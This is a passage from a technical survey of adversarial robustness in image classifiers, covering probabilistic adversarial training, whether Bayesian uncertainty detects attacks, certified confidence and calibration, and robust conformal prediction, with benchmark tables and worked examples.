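If the loss is smooth and the penalty $\gamma$ is large enough, this function has a single peak, so gradient steps are guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, a guarantee PGD lacks. However, the large penalty restricts the guarantee to small perturbations, and the smoothness condition excludes ReLU. In the running example, with the negative margin as the loss, the worst perturbation is $-(2,1)/(2\gamma)$ as long as both hidden units stay on. It reaches the boundary at $\gamma = 2.5$.

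*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* describes the attacker by a single formula instead of a ball. Its adversarial distribution is

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \propto \exp\!\big(-c_1\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c_2 L(x')\big).$$

With $c_2 = 0$ and no limits on the pixel values, this is Gaussian noise with variance $1/(2c_1)$. A larger $c_2$ tilts the noise toward high losses. With the negative margin as the loss and both hidden units on, the tilt moves the centre of the noise by $-c_2\sigma^2\,(2,1)$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ and $c_2 = 20$, the centre moves to $(0.6, -0.2)$, the nearest failing point. This is also the best place to centre the sampling distribution in importance sampling, so attacking the network well and estimating its rare failures well both involve finding the same region.

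### What one fixed Gaussian leaves out

An attacker sees the network first and then chooses a perturbation for each input, which amounts to choosing the mean of the noise. The optimised noise of Bibi and colleagues probably did most of its damage through the mean. An attacker can also choose the covariance. If the attacker spreads the total variance of independent noise, $d\sigma^2$, evenly over $m$ directions that include the gradient, the margin's standard deviation grows from $\sigma\|w\|_2$ to $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}\,\|w\|_2$. Fawzi and colleagues found the same factor, $\sqrt{d/m}$, for partly random attackers. Natural changes such as a shift in brightness move all pixels together and can also line up with the gradient by accident.

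Testing several kinds of independent noise adds less than one would expect. For a linear margin, the effect of the noise is a sum of thousands of small independent terms. This sum is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the terms, so only the variance matters. In PRBench, the standard ResNet-18's prediction stayed the same on 61.9% of images with Gaussian noise of size 0.08 and on 61.0% with Laplace noise of the same nominal size, although Laplace noise has heavier tails.

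This argument fails if the variance is infinite. In *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023) trained networks on images and time series with noise from a family that includes Gaussian, Cauchy and even heavier-tailed distributions. Networks trained on Gaussian noise did worse than the others when the test noise contained occasional large spikes. Networks trained on Cauchy noise did fairly well on every kind, including Gaussian. Several of these experiments were tiny. The main digit network had three units per layer, and the heartbeat data had 100 training recordings. Yuan and colleagues make clear that they study random noise, not attacks.

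Measured robustness also depends on the chosen noise level. The standard network's prediction stayed the same in 97.64% of cases under uniform noise of up to 0.03, but in only 47.07% at 0.12.

### Training for most perturbations or for all of them

Probabilistically robust training is a compromise between noise training and adversarial training. Robey, Chamon and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* presents it as a way to improve accuracy by allowing the model to fail on a small share of perturbations. The version in PRBench draws random perturbations and minimises the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of them, a quantity called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). This is ordinary noise training when $\rho = 1$ and approaches adversarial training as $\rho$ approaches zero.

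In the running example, let the perturbations be uniform with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4. Failures fill a triangle in one corner of the square and make up 1.6% of it. The input is therefore robust if one tolerates a 5% failure rate, but not in the worst case. In the linear calculation above, with thousands of input dimensions, tolerating even a 1% failure rate lowers the required margin from 77 standard deviations to 2.3. This explains why the weaker goal reduces accuracy so little and why it protects so little against an attacker. A method that draws twenty or a hundred perturbations per image can't make $\rho$ small enough to bring the required margin close to its worst-case value.

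PRBench's results agree. Its CVaR-trained ResNet-18 scored 33.45% under 20 steps of PGD but 0.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which typically uses a different loss. Such a drop suggests gradient masking. Training took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD-based adversarial training, although *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* claims that its algorithm needs considerably less computation.

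The table shows four other ResNet-18 networks from PRBench, all for CIFAR-10. AT-PR is a hybrid that runs several PGD attacks and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of failures around it. The last two columns give the accuracy on unperturbed images multiplied by the share of correct answers that stay correct under uniform noise. They leave out the few wrong answers that noise might correct.

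| Training | Unperturbed | Under AutoAttack | Correct answers kept, noise up to 0.12 | Overall accuracy, noise up to 0.03 | Overall accuracy, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 95.46% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

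Adversarial training also improved robustness to noise, but training on noise gave no protection against AutoAttack. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods that target noise, since adversarial training already provides this robustness.

That conclusion depends on how one measures robustness. PRBench measures noise robustness only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise, because a consistently wrong answer isn't usefully robust. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the roughly ten percentage points of ordinary accuracy that a network loses through adversarial training. With weak noise and no attacker, overall accuracy is 93.3% after noise training and 83.5% after adversarial training. Even under noise of up to 0.12, a network trained on Gaussian noise reaches 79.6%, about the same as the adversarially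 trained one. Adversarial training has a clear advantage over both kinds of noise training only when the test noise is stronger than that.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* shows more directly that the two kinds of robustness can move in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues there train on samples from their adversarial distribution, which they draw by combining gradient steps with random noise. They compare the result with ordinary PGD-based training, again on ResNet-18:

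| Data set and training | Unperturbed | Under PGD | Correct under random perturbation, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-based | 82.00% | 45.80% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10, probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-based | 54.50% | 22.48% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-100, probabilistic | 53.54% | 17.50% | 59.78% |

The noise scores would rank these networks in the wrong order for anyone worried about an attacker, although both training methods use adversarial examples.

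Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain in noise to a theorem and to a weighting scheme, and neither explanation is convincing. The theorem bounds the failure probability using a KL divergence. Written out, the bound is

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \frac{\text{average loss under noise}}{\text{smallest loss of any failing input}},$$

which is Markov's inequality. It is very loose. At $(1,0)$, the example network has a loss of 0.313, and the smallest loss of a failing input is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, so the bound is 45% even when the noise is negligible. Lowering the average loss under noise is also just what noise training does, and the paper's own convergence theorem shows that the exactly weighted method would reduce to it.

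In practice, the method weights each example by $e^{-\beta L}$, with a suggested $\beta$ of 0.001. An example with a loss of 10 then gets 99% of the weight of an example with no loss, so the weights hardly matter. Removing them lowered the noise score from 67.12% to 63.98% on a larger CIFAR-100 network but barely changed it on ResNet-18, from 59.78% to 59.83%. Differences between training runs could account for much of this. The gain more likely comes from how the method draws its adversarial examples, since the random steps spread them over a wider region than PGD does.

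## Whether predictive uncertainty rises under attack

A network that fails under attack could still be useful if its uncertainty rose whenever someone tampered with the input. The operator could then reject the inputs with the most uncertain predictions or pass them to a person.

In the example network, this depends on how far the attack goes and on which uncertainty one measures. The table follows an attacker who moves the input from $(1, 0)$ to the nearest failing point, and then to the nearest point where both hidden units are off. The entropy is that of the softmax probabilities without noise, and the spread is the margin's standard deviation at a noise level of 0.5:

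| Input | Distance moved | Margin | Entropy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| $(0.6, -0.2)$ | 0.447 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| $(0, 0)$ | 1 | $-1$ | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so it can reveal an attack that stops there. If the attack continues past the boundary, the entropy returns to its original value, but the network now gives the wrong answer. The spread falls throughout the attack. Linearisation also gives a small spread wherever the gradient is small, and an attacker can choose an input where this is the case.

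Softmax makes this problem worse. With two classes, linearisation gives the standard deviation of the class probability $p$ as $p(1-p)$ times that of the margin. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so a confident answer tends to have a small spread even if it is wrong.

### Experiments in which uncertainty rose

*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) found that Bayesian neural networks become uncertain on adversarial inputs, much as they do under Gaussian noise, and concluded that such networks could help detect attacks.

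*PremiUm-CNN* (Dera, Bouaynaya and colleagues, 2021) makes a more detailed case. In its networks, the weights are random variables and the input is fixed, so the computed uncertainty is epistemic. One version propagates means and covariances through the layers by linearisation and the other by the unscented transformation. Both output a covariance matrix for the class probabilities.

They tested these networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, two sets of radar images and a set of brain scans. Most of the attacks used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step relative of PGD, and some on CIFAR-10 used PGD. All the attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker chose in advance which wrong answer the network should give, such as "3" for the digits.

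The unscented version was more accurate under attack than an ordinary network. Under the strongest attack on the digits, it classified 66.1% correctly, compared with 51.6% for the linearised version and 14.5% for an ordinary network. On the brain scans, a score for overlap between the predicted and true tumour regions fell from 0.853 to 0.817 for the unscented version and from 0.781 to 0.434 for an ordinary network.

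The uncertainty also rose. On the digits, the linearised version's average variance was about 2.4 for weak perturbations and at least 5 for strong attacks, and it rose faster under attack than under Gaussian noise of the same strength. When the attack pushed every image towards the class "3", the covariances between "3" and all other classes were high. Gaussian noise raised the covariances without this pattern. Dera and colleagues conclude that their networks can distinguish a targeted attack from ambient noise.

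The published variances are hard to interpret because they exceed 0.25, the maximum variance for a probability between 0 and 1. They are either in rescaled units or a product of the linear approximation, which can exceed that limit. Part of the rise may also have little to do with errors. In the first layer, each kernel's weights share one variance $s^2$, so a patch $x$ of the image produces an output variance of $s^2\|x\|_2^2$. Noise on the dark background of a digit makes $\|x\|_2$ larger and raises this variance, even if the network still gives the right answer. This effect can't explain why attacks raised the variance faster than equally strong noise, but that could be because attacked images are closer to the decision boundary.

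A warning system also has to work on individual images, but the reported variances and covariances are averages over 10,000 test images, and there are no detection or false-alarm rates. At the medium attack strength, the unscented version still classified 84.9% of the digits correctly, so the averages mostly describe attacks that failed. One would expect this covariance pattern from images whose probability is split between their original class and "3". If an attack made the network almost certain of "3", the small softmax factors would shrink those covariances again.

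None of these attacks was designed to keep the variance low, and they may not even have been strong attacks on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ten-layer unscented network kept 71.1% accuracy under the strongest FGSM attack and 70.5% under PGD, so PGD's 40 steps reduced accuracy hardly more than FGSM's single step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbation limit was slightly above 8/255, the limit at which the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard had reached 65.87% accuracy in late 2020. It would be surprising if a small network without adversarial training had beaten that, although targeted attacks are easier to withstand.

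Dera and colleagues checked for gradient masking. They computed perturbations on a network with the same architecture that did not propagate distributions, and found that these usually did less damage than direct attacks. This is some evidence against masking, but the perturbations may have done less damage only because they transferred poorly between the networks.

Other favourable results have similar limits. *Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which replaces the formulas at each activation with random samples, shows the output covariance for three test images. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) measures uncertainty by randomly switching off units in repeated runs. In its example, the network classified an image correctly with an uncertainty of 0.222, but misclassified it with much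 higher uncertainty under both FGSM and PGD attacks.

*USAD* (2026) reports detection rates for a statistical test that uses uncertainty. At the smallest of eight perturbation sizes, the test detected AutoAttack 75% of the time, compared with 11% for an earlier test called SAMMD. At the second-smallest size, it detected 99.8%. It detected BIM, an iterative attack similar to PGD, less often, with rates of 20%, 63% and 96% at the three smallest sizes. Tests like SAMMD compare whole sets of inputs, so they can show that an attack is under way but not which inputs were altered. The rates are for standard attacks on the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the test might evade it more often.

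### Attacks that leave the network confident

Attackers can also target the uncertainty estimate. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) studied networks that output a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. This distribution should be wide for unfamiliar inputs. Their attacks made the networks' predictions confident on unfamiliar inputs and uncertain on familiar ones.

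*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of Bayesian neural networks. It compares four ways of approximating the distribution of the weights. The closest approximation comes from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which is practical only for small networks.

In their detection test, half of the images are clean and half are under attack. The network rejects the images with the highest entropy first, and the score is its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates. If every attack succeeds and every clean image is classified correctly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that always rejects clean images first scores 12.5%. The last column below is for an attack that also tries to lower the entropy:

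| Data set and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD, also aimed at entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing), HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space method | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Ordinary PGD made most of these networks reject clean images before attacked ones, even though it is designed only to reduce accuracy. The loss keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in a wrong class, so PGD continues past the decision boundary if it has steps left, as in the last row of the example. FGSM takes only one step, and it did not push uncertainty below that of clean images. This difference between the attacks probably explains much of the disagreement with earlier work, since Feng and colleagues note that Rawat and colleagues had tested only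 weak FGSM attacks on digits.

HMC scored 60% on MNIST under the strongest attack, which is better than random rejection, so the paper's statement that all methods came close to the minimum is too strong. On FashionMNIST, however, HMC did worse than random rejection.

Feng and colleagues also checked the code behind earlier positive claims. They found three errors in a 2018 study by Smith and Gal, in which uncertainty seemed to detect attacks on pictures of cats and dogs. One error was applying softmax twice when computing the attack. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than random. Two other papers had reported 97% accuracy under PGD for HMC networks on MNIST, but the corrected figure was 2.19%.

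Bayesian uncertainty is also used to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Feng and colleagues attacked only the unfamiliar images, lowering their entropy until CIFAR-10 networks rejected nearly all the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones. The networks' score for recognising unfamiliar images fell from 77–81% to about 15%. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) likewise found that a perturbation of size 0.5 nearly erased the difference in entropy between MNIST digits and unfamiliar characters. Lowering the entropy of unfamiliar images was harder than raising that of familiar ones.

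Attacks can also lower uncertainty in networks that aren't Bayesian. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 16 data sets. PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, with pixel changes of up to 1/255, lowered accuracy and entropy on most of the data sets. The paper proposes a form of adversarial training to restore the uncertainty.

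There is some evidence that adversarial training helps uncertainty remain a useful sign of errors under attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) measures how often a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. For an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, this was 86.8% on clean images and 77.7% under 100 steps of PGD, while accuracy fell from 85.1% to 54.4%. Uncertainty perhaps remained useful because attacks can't push images far past such a network's decision boundary. The result doesn't show that uncertainty can detect attacks, because the PGD figure compares right and wrong answers on images that are all under attack.

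A reliable detector of adversarial inputs may be about as hard to build as a robust classifier. Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Tramèr that such a detector can be converted into a robust classifier, although the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation. They conclude that claims of strong detection deserve the same scrutiny as claims of robustness.

### Certificates for confidence and calibration

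Randomized smoothing can provably limit how far an attacker can move the reported uncertainty. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), by Kumar and colleagues, applies it to the network's confidence instead of the vote, averaging the confidence over noisy copies of the input. The limits on how far a perturbation can shift the vote shares then apply to this average. In the example network at a noise level of 0.5, the average is 0.70, and a perturbation of length 0.2 can lower it to no less than 0.55 or raise it to no more than 0.82.

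The bound is also useful to someone who receives an input that may already be altered. If the average confidence is 0.90 and the attacker could have moved the input by at most 0.2, the average confidence on the original was at least 0.81, so the attacker can't have turned a low-confidence input into a high-confidence one. Like the voting certificate, the bound doesn't hold for a single run of the network.

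A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A bound on one confidence value doesn't show whether this holds. To measure calibration error, one can group the network's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

Emde and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, extend certificates to calibration. For each input, they require guarantees that the predicted class stays the same and that its confidence stays within known bounds. It then remains to find how large the calibration error can become if the attacker picks the worst confidence within each input's bounds.

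Calibration error can become very large even if no answer changes. Suppose a network gives 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.80, and 80 of them are right. With the same noise and perturbation limit as above, each confidence can move anywhere between 0.67 and 0.89. Lowering all of them to 0.67 produces a calibration error of 13 percentage points. Lowering the right answers to 0.67 and raising the wrong ones to 0.89 produces an error of 44 points. This is the certificate's upper limit, although a real attacker may not reach it.

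Robust accuracy doesn't guarantee robust calibration. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), perturbations aimed at the entropy exposed weaknesses in the calibration of an adversarially trained model that was nominally robust to standard attacks.

### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible classes. An unsure network returns a large set, and the probability that the set contains the true class is called its coverage. For a coverage of 90%, the basic method has three steps:

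1. Run the network on labelled examples that it wasn't trained on, and record a score for each true class, such as its softmax probability.
2. Choose a threshold that about 90% of these scores reach.
3. For a new input, return every class whose score reaches the threshold.

The guarantee holds for any network if the new input comes from the same distribution as the labelled examples, but an attack breaks this condition. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with showing that coverage then fails, and with the first remedy based on randomized smoothing.

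Robust conformal prediction keeps coverage at 90% for every perturbation up to a given size. Most methods compute the lowest or highest score that an attacker could produce and use it to adjust the prediction set. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) bounds this worst-case score using the network's steepest slope, which takes only one run of the network per input. Smoothing-based methods work for any network, but early ones needed about 10,000 runs per input to produce reasonably small sets.

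Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduce this to a single run on one noisy copy. They add noise once to each labelled example and once to each new input. For a nominal coverage of $1-\alpha$, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $r$, the coverage under attack is then at least

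$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The proof starts from the probability, over the noise, that a given input's prediction set contains its true class. Smoothing gives a lower bound on this probability under attack. The bound is a convex function of the original probability, so the average of the bounds over all inputs is at least the bound at the average probability, which is the formula above. One run is enough because the proof doesn't require estimating the probability for any single input.

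With noise of 0.5 and perturbations of up to 0.25, prediction sets with a nominal coverage of 90% are guaranteed only 78% coverage under attack. Guaranteeing 90% requires a nominal coverage of 96.3%, which makes the sets larger.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the new method's sets were about as large as those that BinCP, an earlier smoothing method, produced with 64 to 128 runs per input. On 5,000 ImageNet images with a large model, the new method took under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 runs took almost six hours. Average set size can be misleading. A method that returns one class for half of the images and all 1,000 classes for the rest has an average set size of about 500, but it may be more useful than one that always returns 100 classes.

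Zargarbashi and colleagues also applied the idea to street scenes, where the set is the part of an image that might show a car or a pedestrian. Protection against perturbations of up to 0.06 enlarged this area by about a third, from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image for cars and from 18.9% to 25.2% for pedestrians. Pedestrians covered only 1.6% of the image, so much of the excess was present before the protection was added.

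The single-run method can give the same image quite different prediction sets on different runs. It also requires that the attacker not know the random noise in advance, because an attacker can break the coverage if the noise is fixed.

In a later paper, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a similar argument to approve or reject individual predictions. A cheap check replaces the full smoothing certificate, and the guarantee is that at most 5% of inputs, on average, are both approved and misclassified relative to their unperturbed version. On ImageNet, for perturbations of up to 0.14, the results were:

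| Method | Predictions approved | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap check alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap check, then full certificate if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The 5% is a share of all inputs, so with 56.1% approved, the guarantee allows up to about 9% of the approved predictions to be wrong in this sense. The 5% is also an average, so the errors could be concentrated in one class.

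A coverage guarantee doesn't limit the size of the prediction sets, since a set of all classes always contains the right one. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes attacks that enlarge the sets until they are uninformative. An attacker who can't hide an error may still be able to cause false alarms.

Language models can also come under pressure from persuasive but wrong messages, which certificates for small changes in pixel values don't cover. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested ordinary conformal prediction on four models under unanimous pressure towards a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen, about 72% for Llama and about 74% for Mistral. Only Gemma stayed near the target.
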